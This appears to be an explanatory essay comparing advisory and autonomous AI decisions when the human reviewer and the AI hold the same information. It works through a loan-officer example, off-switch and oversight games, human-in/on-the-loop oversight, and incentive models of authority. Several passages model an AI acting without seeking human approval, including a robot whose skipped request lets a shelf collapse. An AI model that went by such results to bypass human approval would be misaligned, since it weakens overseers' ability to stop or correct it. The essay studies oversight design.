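# AI That Advises a Human and AI That Decides: Does the Difference Matter When Both Have the Same Information?

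## What it means to advise, to authorise and to decide on equal information

Organisations can use artificial intelligence in two ways to settle individual cases, such as who gets a loan or which patient a doctor sees first. The system can recommend a decision that a person then puts into effect, or its output can take effect without anyone's approval. Defenders of the first arrangement usually assume that the person knows something the system does not. The comparison is harder when the person knows nothing about the case that the system does not. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have all studied whether the two arrangements still differ in that case, often using the same words for different things.

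Suppose someone applies for a loan. A scoring model estimates the risk from the applicant's income, length of employment, housing and repayment history. A loan officer sees the same file, has never met the applicant and has no other source of information. The lender can let the model decide, sending an offer if the score is good enough and a refusal if it isn't. Or the lender can give the officer the score as a recommendation and hold the letter until she signs it. If she reads the file, agrees and signs, the applicant gets the same letter as if the model had decided, though perhaps a little later.

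On one view, the officer's signature makes no substantive difference. This view has two versions, which need separate evidence. For the first, Bader's *The autonomy paradox* describes a human who still approves the decision, but only after the AI has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default. The AI has then largely produced the officer's agreement. The second version holds that an officer who thinks freely and carefully will reach the same decision as a good model if she has the same file and the same aim. Proof that people defer to machines would support the first version but have no bearing on the second, which would hold even for an officer no machine could influence.

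The rival view is that the signature changes responsibility, incentives or safety even when it changes no outcome. The officer now answers for the refusal, has a reason to read the file, and could have stopped the letter if the file had contained something absurd. According to Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans*, a human officer or credit committee still signs off on how a bank accounts for the risk of unpaid loans because the process has to be verifiable and auditable. That reason doesn't depend on the human knowing more than the AI. Responsibility supports the rival view less than it seems to, though, because financial regulators generally hold the firm accountable for harm whether or not an employee signed, so the signature may only shift blame within the firm. Taking the blame is also different from deciding. In the blog post *Does the human still make the decision?*,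 benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, points out that a person who makes no decisions and is happy to take the blame would satisfy a rule requiring only accountability.

### Advice, authorisation and autonomous decision

An advisory AI recommends decisions that take effect only when a person authorises them. Authorising a recommended decision means putting it into effect while having the power to refuse it. An AI decision is autonomous when it takes effect without a person authorising that case.

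The words "that case" matter because people are involved in every scoring model. Someone at the lender chose the threshold, which bankers call the cut-off score. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, with text from 2007), a chapter in the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's examination manual for credit card lenders, defines it as the point below which a bank will not extend credit. Choosing that point affects every later decision but does not authorise any of them. According to the chapter, some banks also set a band of scores within which a person gives applicants an additional review. Such a bank can use autonomous AI above and below the band and advisory AI within it.

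Authorising also requires the power to refuse. An officer who may refuse but never does is still authorising, however carelessly, but a clerk who must press "send" on whatever arrives is not. This definition is deliberately minimal, so that the evidence can show what a signature alone achieves. The law often requires more, under the name of meaningful human involvement. Economists draw a related distinction between formal authority (the recognised right to decide) and real authority (effective control over the decision).

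Engineers and regulators tend to describe the same arrangements by placing a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them. The easiest way to apply the test is to ask what happens when she is absent. If decisions wait for her return, she is in the loop, and if they still take effect, she is on it or out of it.

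The glossary of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) lists four levels, and the loan can be handled at any of them. The report surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators.

| Level | In the loan case | If the officer does nothing | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human support | The model recommends and the officer decides | No letter goes out | Advisory AI |
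| Human in the loop | The model prepares the decision and the officer must approve it | No letter goes out | Advisory AI |
| Human on the loop | The model's decision takes effect and the officer can intervene | The letter goes out | Autonomous AI decision |
| Human out of the loop | The model's decision takes effect with no officer involved | The letter goes out | Autonomous AI decision |

The dividing line is therefore between approval and veto. An officer who can strike names from a list each afternoon before the letters go out has real influence, but the decisions are still autonomous, because a letter goes out even if she never looked at it. Baum and Laux also count slower supervision as "on the loop". An auditor might review last week's refusals, or a manager might set limits in advance and revise them after seeing results, but neither can change a letter that has already been sent.

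Their account also gives some reason to doubt the rival view. Baum and Laux argue that a supervisor who lets a sound letter pass has not caused it, but her presence makes a difference because she would have stopped a defective one. A veto can therefore provide the safety that people expect from a signature. They also hold that a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may protect people better than an officer in the loop who approves by rote. If safety is the signature's only purpose, requiring one in every case needs some further argument.

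Writers do not agree on the labels. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, reserve "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively. They use "AI in the loop" for systems in which a person retains final authority. By that usage, the officer who sees a score but decides every loan herself is not a human in the loop. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) follows the more common usage, in which a human "in" the loop approves decisions and a human "on" the loop can veto them. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, does the same, and its example of a human in the loop is a pilot who explicitly authorises each stage of an engagement.

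It also matters which decision the person authorises. The officer may sign the approval while a model sets the credit limit and the price, and an earlier model may have picked the people who received an offer to apply. The FDIC chapter lists all of these as ordinary uses of scores. Baum and Laux accept that a person's place depends on where one draws the boundary of the process, and that the same person can be a gate for one part and a switch for another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) puts the user as "approver" at the fourth of five levels, just below full autonomy, because the agent involves the user only when it fails, meets a high-risk state or needs an approval. Its table of levels also lists "meaningless approvals" as a risk.

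benjosaur gives the best illustration of how earlier steps eat into a final decision. A government asks the public about a proposed law and uses AI to sort the replies into themes. Officials then choose the policy, and on paper the choice is wholly theirs. But deciding which themes matter already involves judgement, and the themes limit which policies look reasonable afterwards. The loan officer is better off than those officials if she has the complete file in front of her. Give her a digest of it and she is in their position.

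Many organisations are now considering whether to move from having a human approve each action to letting the system act while a human can stop it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found that almost all interviewees agreed that the first arrangement, human in the loop, is the current default, and that they widely expected the second, human on the loop, to follow. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, described building confidence in a system and then gradually reducing human involvement. Some finance firms have gone further. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 17% of risk and compliance applications were autonomous systems already in production.

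### Three things that equal information can mean

"Equal information", used without qualification, means only that the officer and the model have the same evidence about the case. This is a stricter condition than giving both the same file. If the file includes a letter in which the applicant explains a missed payment, but the scoring model takes only numerical entries, the officer has evidence that the model lacks. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) takes this approach, examining whether the human's and the AI's decisions each carry information that the other does not use.

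The officer can also have less information than the model, as when she sees only a summary of the file. Her information is then redundant, meaning that it adds nothing to what the model has, but it is not equal. This case fits Bader's description better than the equal case does. It also calls for a different remedy, because she needs the full file, whereas an officer who already has it may not need anything more.

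A loan officer and a scoring model can differ in how well they use the same file, and either can judge it better. The model draws on statistics from a great many past borrowers, and no officer can weigh a dozen entries against each other in that way. According to the FDIC chapter, properly designed models are usually more reliable than judgemental methods, but a model built on data from years of growth may predict poorly how borrowers behave in a recession. An officer who remembers earlier recessions might do better then.

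Baum and Laux ask whether a person forms her judgement independently of the system or through it, which accuracy figures don't measure. Their test is whether she could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning passes this test, but a surgeon whose view of the tissue comes from an AI overlay does not. An officer who has spent years looking at files with the score printed at the top may be coming to depend on the score as the surgeon depends on the overlay. If so, her signature is not a second opinion, however much she has read.

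The remaining sense concerns what the people involved want. The FICO score, the best-known US credit score, ranks consumers by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent within 24 months. A lender also cares about how much it would lose, and perhaps about keeping a family that has banked there for decades. Credit scoring is generally not good at predicting the size of the loss, according to the FDIC chapter. The applicant might much prefer a smaller loan to a refusal. An officer can understand all this from ordinary experience with lenders and borrowers, without any extra fact about this applicant. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* treats frequent departures from the score as a sign of a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's policies or objectives. An officer on commission, however, may know the lender's aims perfectly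 well without sharing them.

So the officer and the model can have identical evidence while the model weighs it better and the officer better understands what the loan is for. Her signature could then make the decisions less accurate about default but closer to what the lender intended. The view that a signature changes nothing of substance therefore requires the two to be at least roughly equal in evidence, in skill at weighing it, and in understanding of the loan's purpose. Showing that they have the same evidence is not enough. The literature on complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, separates the first two. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses a model of complementarity based on asymmetries of information and of capability. Neither asymmetry covers a difference in understanding what the decision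 is for.

### What the condition takes away

The usual defence of human review is that people know things the system does not. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of empirical studies, states that humans have access to contextual information that models often lack. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) likewise treats differences in information as one potential source of gains from combining humans and models. Bank supervisors apply the same idea to overrides, which are human decisions that depart from the system's recommendation. According to the FDIC chapter, when a bank's management overrides the cut-off score, it adds information that the scoring system does not consider.

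When an officer and an AI system have the same information, she cannot defend departing from its recommendation by saying she has information the system lacks. She must be processing the evidence differently, pursuing a different aim, or making a mistake. The first two can be good reasons, but she has to show that she processes the evidence or understands the aim better in cases like this one, which is much harder than pointing out that she has met the applicant.

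Private knowledge also has dangers. BankersOnline, a trade site for US bankers, described one in an article published shortly before 2000. A loan officer who knows, or feels he knows, a 37-year-old white male applicant may override the system's refusal, but may not do the same for a 64-year-old Hispanic woman with the same score. An officer who has only the file cannot favour an applicant in this way, although she can still be biased in how she reads it.

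Equal information is also hard to maintain. An officer with the power to refuse can make enquiries by phone, and after the call she and the model no longer have the same information. Whether she calls depends on her incentives, so the main effect of requiring her signature may be the enquiries it prompts. Lenders can also give their models correspondence and notes along with the numbers, which reduces what only the officer knows.

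The override rate is the share of cases in which the human's decision differs from the AI's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give to language models in decision-making, notes that automation bias can turn some uses that are nominally under human control into autonomous decision-making without anyone choosing this.

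When the officer and the model have the same information, the override rate is a poor measure of whether the officer matters, because good judgement and no judgement would both produce a low rate. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated human approval of similar actions may indicate that an organisation can safely automate them, but an officer who had stopped reading the files would produce the same run of approvals. Bank examiners worry about the opposite pattern, and the FDIC chapter treats a high volume of overrides as equivalent to having no cut-off score. Telling good judgement from no judgement requires cases in which the model is wrong and the file shows it, and a record of whether the officer signed.

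## Models of information: when the two arrangements give the same result

The strongest support for the view that the officer's signature changes nothing is a basic result of decision theory. A rational person never expects to do worse by learning more before she chooses, because she could ignore what she learns. She also gains nothing by learning what she already knows.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a piece of evidence as the amount by which using it optimally lowers the decider's expected loss. The marginal value of an AI's output to a particular person is then the value of her evidence and the output together, minus the value of her evidence alone.

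Suppose a good loan earns the lender 10, a bad loan loses it 30, and 70% of applicants would repay. Lending to everyone would lose 2 per applicant, so a lender with no files should refuse everyone and earn nothing. Suppose also that the files split the applicants into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance of repaying and the other with a 50% chance. A loan to the stronger group earns 6 on average, and a loan to the weaker group loses 10. A lender who reads the files lends only to the stronger group and earns 3 per applicant, so the files are worth 3 per applicant. If an officer who has read a file also receives a score that a model computed from that file, and she was already using the file as well as anyone could, her decisions stay the same. The lender still earns 3 per applicant, so the score is worth nothing to her.

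Statisticians call evidence that adds nothing to other evidence a garbling of it. A garbling of an applicant's file is anything that someone could produce from the file alone, perhaps with random noise added. A one-word digest that puts applicants in the right group 80% of the time is a garbling. A lender who has only the digest lends to the people labeled strong, 82% of whom repay, and earns 1.4 per applicant instead of 3. An exact score is a garbling without noise. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one source of evidence is at least as useful as another to every rational decider, whatever her stakes, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first.

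### The off-switch game

AI safety researchers came to the question of who should decide by asking whether a machine would let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot with one possible action, which is worth some amount U to a human. U may be positive or negative. The robot's objective is to maximise U, but it has only a probability distribution over U, whereas the human knows its value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

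| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would switch it off | Payoff if the human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the human | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Waiting corresponds to advisory AI, and acting at once corresponds to an autonomous AI decision. The main theorem is that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot's distribution gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

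For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth -30. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 8, because the human lets the good action through and stops the bad one, so the robot gains 6 by waiting. In general, the gain is the smaller of the expected benefit of the good cases (here 8) and the expected harm of the bad ones (here 6). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the rule that information never has negative value, since the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive.

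This argument for requiring a human's authorisation may not apply generally, because the human in the game has an advantage that a loan officer may lack. She knows what she wants and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that she cannot write her preferences down correctly for the robot, so the only way to use what she knows is to let her decide.

If the robot is certain of U, the human's advantage disappears and so does the gain from waiting. A corollary shows that waiting is then optimal only if the human is perfectly rational, and even then it only ties with the robot's own best choice. If she might make a mistake, the robot does better to make that choice at once. The same paper considers a human whose choices are unrelated to U, like coin tosses. Asking her never beats the better of acting and switching off, however uncertain the robot is. This also applies to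 an officer who approves everything she receives.

### When each side's information is redundant

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, so it is the better guide to the equal-information case. The human and the AI each receive an observation that depends on a randomly drawn state of the world. As before, the AI then acts, waits or turns itself off, and if it waits, the human decides whether the action goes ahead. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. Garber and colleagues study the pairs of policies, one for each player, that earn the highest expected payoff.

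They call the AI's observations redundant if someone who already has the human's observation would learn nothing more about the state from the AI's. The human's observations are redundant if someone who already has the AI's observation would learn nothing more about the state from hers. In the original off-switch game, only the human observes her preferences, so the AI's observations are redundant and hers are not.

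Their key proposition is that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits for the human if the AI's observations are redundant, and one in which it never waits if the human's are. In either case, the better-informed player must know everything the other knows, but not the full state.

If the AI knows everything the human knows, it can work out what she would do in every case and do it without asking, so asking cannot lead to any result that the AI couldn't reach alone. If the human is better informed, the AI's observation is a garbling of hers, so replacing it with hers cannot lower the best achievable payoff. In this improved game, leaving everything to the human is optimal. Her decisions don't use the AI's observation, so they earn the same payoff in the original game, and leaving everything to her must be optimal there too.

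Suppose the officer and the model have the same evidence. Each one's observations are then redundant given the other's, so both halves of the proposition apply. In one optimal arrangement the officer authorises every decision, and in another the model never asks her. Because both are optimal, they earn the same, and the lender loses nothing by giving either one sole authority.

If neither her observation nor the model's adds anything to the other, she and the model each assign the applicant the same chance of repaying as someone who had seen both observations would. With the same probability and the same payoffs, they make the same decision in every case, except possibly in exact ties.

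Both players in the game are ideal reasoners who extract all the information in their observations. An officer who overlooks half the entries in a file would count as having received a less informative observation than the model, so the result doesn't apply to her.

Garber and colleagues let the human and the AI exchange messages without penalty before they act. If the human can communicate everything she observes, there is an optimal arrangement in which the AI never asks. If the AI can communicate everything it observes, there is one in which it always asks. Who has private information therefore matters only when something prevents them from sharing it. For example, a lender has less reason to require a loan officer's signature once the model has her notes.

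### What unequal information changes

The File Deletion Game, an example from the same paper, shows how much the result depends on the condition. A person wants an AI assistant to delete some files by running some code. Her computer has version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The code is either legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. If the code doesn't run, the payoff is 0. Otherwise it is as follows.

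| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks before running anything. The person knows her version but cannot tell which code she is approving. The average payoff of saying yes is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Always asking therefore has an average payoff of 1 across the four equally likely states.

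The best policy is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. Running legacy code loses at most 1. When the AI asks, the person can infer that the code is modern, so she can correctly agree on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0. This policy yields 7/4. An AI that never asked would do worst, earning only 1/2. If either could tell the other what they had observed, the code would run exactly when it was compatible, the payoff would be 2, and it would make no difference which of them decided.

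| Arrangement | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The AI never asks | 1/2 |
| The AI always asks | 1 |
| The AI runs legacy code and asks about modern code | 7/4 |
| They pool what they know and either one decides | 2 |

When the AI and the human have unequal information, the arrangement matters a great deal, and the best one has the AI decide some cases itself and request authorisation for others. The requests work partly because they are rare. If the AI refers only doubtful cases, the person can treat a referral as evidence about the case, which she could not do if it referred every case.

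Garber and colleagues prove that when the human learns more, the AI should not always ask more often. In a variant with three operating system versions, the person at first sees only the first digit of her version number, and the best policy is for the AI always to ask. When she can see the full number, the best policy is for the AI to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 while her share of the decisions falls. They also show that giving the AI less information can lead it to ask less. They leave open whether such cases are common outside constructed examples. Even so, a lender cannot assume that a better-informed officer should always sign off on more decisions.

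### What the result assumes

The equal-information result requires that the human and the AI want the same thing, the human makes no mistakes, review costs nothing, and the interaction happens only once. Garber and colleagues state all four conditions, and none of them holds in an ordinary lending department.

When both arrangements produce the same decisions, they differ only in the officer's time, so if review takes any time at all, an otherwise perfect model should decide alone. The burden of review does more harm when information is unequal. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies a human who privately knows her values and an AI that privately knows how good its proposal is. Asking and overseeing both carry a penalty. In its example, a warehouse robot's sensors detect a failing shelf bracket that the floor operator cannot see. A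 safe retrieval is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one loses her 840. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects a gain of 49 and would let the robot proceed even if it asked. The penalty for asking is 100, so a robot that anticipates her answer proceeds without asking, and the shelf collapses.

The operator in this example has the power to refuse and the right values, and she reasons correctly from what she knows. The harm occurs because she learns nothing from a request for approval. If both sides understood a request to mean "there is a hazard", she would stop the robot, and Tong calculates an average improvement of 96 over a robot that never asks. The problem would also disappear if she had the sensor reading. If the robot had her values and could cancel its own proposal, which it cannot do in the model, nobody would need to incur the 100.

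The earlier argument assumes a single round, but it also holds over repeated rounds if both sides see the same outcomes as well as the same files, because they remain equally informed throughout. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models such rounds, in which the AI chooses whether to act or ask and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The argument stops applying if only one of them learns from the results. In Tong's repeated version, the operator gradually learns about the robot's proposals from its requests and from what happens after the proposals go ahead, until her own rule of thumb comes close to the best joint policy. These games do not cover whether an officer with the right to refuse works harder at reading files, which is a question about incentives.

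The two remaining assumptions, shared goals and a human who makes no mistakes, need more attention.

### The same file and different stakes

Under the lender's earlier figures of 10 for a good loan and −30 for a bad one, approving is worth 10p − 30(1 − p), where p is the chance that the applicant repays. This is positive when p exceeds 0.75. If the officer instead counts a bad loan as a loss of 50, because she thinks about the months of collection calls or what default does to a family, approving is worth 10p − 50(1 − p) to her. This is positive only when p exceeds about 0.833.

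The officer and the model now have the same file and the same estimate of p, but they still reach different decisions on applicants whose chance of repaying is between 75% and 83.3%. For an applicant at 80%, the model's figures give an expected gain of 2 and hers give an expected loss of 2. Outside that range they reach the same decision, so requiring her signature doesn't change the outcome.

Whether her refusals within the band help the lender depends on whose figure is right. If the lender really does lose 50 on a bad loan once it counts everything, the model has the wrong objective and her refusals correct for it. If the true figure is 30, each refusal at 80% costs the lender 2. This is a simple version of the off-switch game, since the officer's extra information is about what the decision is for. But that information is a single number, so she can tell the lender that a bad loan costs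 50, and the lender can raise the cut-off to 0.833. The model then makes the same decisions without her.

The case for keeping her authorised therefore rests on the claim that some of what she knows about the lender's purposes is hard to write down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simply assume this about human preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) offers a reason to take the assumption seriously, which is that a person may have several utility functions in mind and be unable to rank some outcomes. An officer may have no figure for how many defaults it is worth accepting to keep a family that has banked with the lender for decades, in which case she has none to pass on. But if she has no stable ranking, it is unclear whether her signature on a given day expresses the lender's purposes any better than a fixed rule would.

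### Errors, and when review pays

Real officers and real models both make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) covers the case where the human sometimes makes the wrong choice. The expected gain from asking her is the chance that the action is bad, times the chance that she stops it, times the harm avoided. The expected loss is the chance that the action is good, times the chance that she wrongly stops it, times the benefit lost. The robot should act without asking when the expected loss is greater than the expected gain.

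Add the price of the officer's time and apply this to a whole stream of decisions, and review pays only if

AI error rate × share of errors caught × loss avoided per catch

is greater than

AI correct rate × share of correct decisions wrongly reversed × loss caused per reversal + cost of review.

If a lender's model is wrong in 5% of 1,000 decisions, it makes 50 errors, and an officer who catches 40% of them corrects 20. If she also wrongly reverses 3% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds about 28 errors, and the lender would do better without her, assuming that all errors cost the same. If she wrongly reverses only 1%, she adds between 9 and 10, and review is useful as long as 1,000 reviews cost less than the 10 or so errors they prevent overall. She corrects as many errors as she adds when she wrongly reverses about 2.1% of the correct decisions.

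The break-even rate of wrong reversals falls as the model improves. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time and the officer still catches 40% of its errors, she breaks even when she wrongly reverses about 0.4% of its correct decisions. An officer who improved decisions last year may therefore make them worse this year, even if her own performance hasn't changed.

But lending errors don't all cost the same. Suppose the officer reviews only applications that the model would approve, and 5% of them would be bad loans. Every bad loan she stops saves 30, and every good one she stops costs 10. If she catches 40% of the bad loans and wrongly reverses 3% of the good ones, 1,000 reviews save 600 and lose 285, so the careless officer of the previous example is now well worth employing. If she reviews refusals instead, a wrong reversal loses 30 and a right one gains only 10. A lender could therefore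 sensibly require a signature on approvals and leave refusals to the model, although concern for applicants would suggest roughly the opposite.

These figures all assume that the officer stops bad loans at a much higher rate than good ones. That is a demanding assumption when she and the model have the same information. If the model has already drawn everything it can from the file, the remaining bad loans look exactly like the good ones, and any rule she follows will stop both at the same rate. Suppose she stops one in ten of each. She saves 150 on the 5 bad loans and loses 950 on the 95 good ones. She can do better only if she sees something in the file that the model gets wrong. Experiments can measure how often officers and other reviewers do this.

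Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different model, in which the human errs more often when little is at stake. If the robot's distribution over U is a bell curve, the gain from waiting is its variance times a measure of how sharply the human's approval rises with U, minus the size of the robot's best estimate times the probability that she overrules it. The variance measures the robot's uncertainty about U, which the human doesn't share. If she knows nothing more than the robot, the variance is zero, and waiting can only lose value through her overruling the robot. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It is clear what the car should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the toddler shouldn't have an off switch.

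*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* criticises the 2017 analysis for modelling a person who errs as someone trying to minimise her own utility. The objection is fair as psychology, but it doesn't change the condition under which human review is worthwhile. With only two options, a mistake always means choosing the worse one, and the condition depends only on how often she makes mistakes and how much they reduce her utility.

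### Counting the same evidence twice

An officer can also make mistakes when she combines the model's recommendation with her own reading. Amin and colleagues treat the improvement that an AI brings to a person's decisions as the marginal value of its output minus a penalty for using the output badly. When the output is redundant, its marginal value is zero, so only the penalty is left. Redundant advice therefore cannot help a person who already uses her own evidence well, and it may make her decisions worse.

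The misuse they study is correlation neglect, treating two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence. In a medical example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the doctor and the AI both reacted to the same smudge on the same X-ray, the second flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%.

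The same mistake can put the officer on the wrong side of the cut-off. Suppose half of a pool of applicants repay, and a correct reading of one applicant's file raises the chance of repayment to 70%. The officer estimates 70%, sees that the model's estimate is also 70%, and takes the agreement as confirmation. Counting the file twice raises her estimate to about 84%. She approves the loan, although at 70% she should have refused it, and the lender loses an average of 2 on each such loan.

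Amin and colleagues work this out for a person estimating an unknown quantity, with squared error as the loss. The person and the AI each average some of the available cues, or separate pieces of evidence, and using more cues gives greater precision. Here b is the precision of what everyone knows in advance, h is the human's precision, a is the AI's, and λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. A person who ignores the correlation created by the shared cues has an expected loss of 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = b + h + a. The loss is 1/(b + a) for the AI alone and 1/(b + h) for the human alone.

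These losses define three regimes. In impairment, the person alone does best. In complementarity, the two together do better than either alone. In automation, the AI alone does best. Which regimes occur as the AI improves depends on the overlap. If b and h are both 1, the pattern is as follows.

| Overlap | As the AI's precision rises from zero |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Complementarity, then automation |
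| 0.5 to 0.75 | Impairment, then complementarity, then automation |
| Above 0.75 | Impairment, then automation as soon as the AI is more precise than the human |

Complementarity ends when the AI's precision reaches the automation threshold, which falls as overlap rises. The threshold is about 1.55 times the person's precision with an overlap of 0.45, and about 1.1 times with an overlap of 0.67. With an overlap of 0.67, advice from an AI less than 0.68 times as precise as the person makes her perform worse.

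Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. But in their model, an AI becomes more precise by using more of the cues it can access, so those cues limit its precision. If an officer knows a great deal that never reaches the AI, the AI may never be precise enough to reach the threshold for automation. The conclusion also depends entirely on correlation neglect. A person who combined the sources correctly would never do worse with the AI's output than without it, and would never do worse than the AI alone.

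The overlap figure can mislead in the loan officer's case. It measures how much of the AI's information the human already has, whereas the question about her signature is how much of her information the AI already has. Suppose the model uses ten cues and the officer has four of them and no others. The overlap is only 0.4, which Amin and colleagues class as low and favourable to advice, but the AI already has everything she knows. For b = h = 1, the formulas give the following losses (lower is better).

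| What the two know | Officer alone | AI alone | Officer with advice, neglecting correlation | Officer with advice, combining correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally precise, nothing in common | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| The same cues | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| The officer has 4 of the AI's 10 cues | 0.500 | 0.286 | 0.321 | 0.286 |

When the officer and the model have different evidence, advice greatly improves the decisions of both kinds of officer. When they have the same cues, an officer who neglects the correlation does worse with the recommendation than either she or the model would do alone. When she has only some of the model's cues, advice helps her a good deal, but she still does worse than the model.

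This also holds for other numbers. If all the officer's cues are among the AI's, the overlap is h/a, and her loss with advice is greater than the AI's alone whenever b + a is greater than h. That is always true, because the AI has at least as many cues as she does. An officer who combines the sources correctly avoids this extra loss, but she can only match the AI, and to do so she needs to know that its recommendation is based on the file she already has.

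## Models of incentives: how the right to decide changes behaviour

In the models so far, each player has some evidence before the game begins. But a loan officer has to read the file to get hers, which takes effort. Whether she makes that effort depends partly on what her reading can change, which depends on who has the right to decide. Economists first studied this problem in firms made up only of people.

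### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how the person with the formal right to decide can differ from the person who actually decides. A manager hires a subordinate to look into several projects that initially look alike. Each of them can make an effort to learn what the projects are worth. The effort reveals either the value of every project or nothing, and more effort makes success more likely. The manager's favourite project earns her a profit of B. The subordinate's favourite gives him a private benefit of b, such as easier work or a better career, and earns the manager αB on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far she can trust his choice. Some projects are so bad that neither of them would pick one without knowing its value.

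Suppose the manager has formal authority. If she has learned the values, she picks her favourite and ignores the subordinate's advice. If only the subordinate has learned them, he recommends his own favourite. She approves it, because refusing earns her nothing and approving earns her αB on average. The subordinate then has real authority, although the manager has the formal right to decide.

Her approval in this case is a rubber stamp, but it isn't lazy or irrational. Her right to refuse can still be useful when she is uninformed. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the plausible projects would lose her money, she can withhold approval until the subordinate gives her evidence she can verify that rules it out. An officer who sees only a digest of the file could likewise withhold her signature until she gets the rest of it.

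Let E be the manager's chance of being informed and e the subordinate's. For given levels of effort, the right to decide is worth E × e × (1 − α) × B to the manager, so it matters only when both are informed and want different things. If α is 1, their aims coincide and the right is worth nothing, which fits the earlier equivalence result. If α is 0.9, the right is worth a tenth of B when both are always informed, and less when either may be uninformed.

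If an advisory AI takes the subordinate's place and a loan officer takes the manager's, the officer's marginal benefit from raising her chance of being informed is (1 − αe)B. This is 0.75B when the AI is informed half the time and α is 0.5, but only about 0.1B when the AI is informed 95% of the time and α is 0.95. A better adviser gives her less reason to investigate, so giving her formal authority doesn't ensure that she will know much when she uses it.

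Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without approval and the manager can stop the project later at some cost. She intervenes only when the loss from his choice exceeds that cost. A human on the loop is in the manager's position. Her control and the subordinate's initiative both fall between their levels under required approval and under full delegation.

### Who reads the file

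Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this model to an organisation with an AI and a human employee. In the loan case, the organisation is the lender and the employee is the officer. The AI finds the lender's best option with probability E, at no extra cost. The officer learns the value of every option with probability e, and the effort this takes has a disutility g(e) for her, which rises more and more steeply as e increases. The lender gives one of them final authority before the officer chooses her effort. The one without authority can report what they know to the one who decides.

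The officer's favourite option is worth b to her and αB to the lender, and the lender's favourite is worth B to the lender and βb to the officer. The expected payoffs are as follows.

| Who decides | Lender's payoff | Officer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The officer | eαB + (1 − e)EB | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) |
| The AI | EB + (1 − E)eαB | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |

When the officer decides, she chooses her favourite option if she has learned the values, and otherwise takes the AI's suggestion if there is one. When the AI decides, the lender gets its best option whenever the AI has found it, and the officer's suggestion matters only when the AI has not.

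She raises her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it gained. Writing g′(e) for that extra cost, her effort satisfies

- (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e) when she decides
- (1 − E)b = g′(e) when the AI decides

If the human decides, learning gets her b instead of the AI's suggestion, which is worth Eβb to her on average. If the AI decides, her learning matters only in the share 1 − E of cases where the AI finds nothing. Since β is at most 1, she works at least as hard when she decides. Athey and colleagues describe the danger of letting the AI decide as the human's temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". In both arrangements, she works less as the AI improves.

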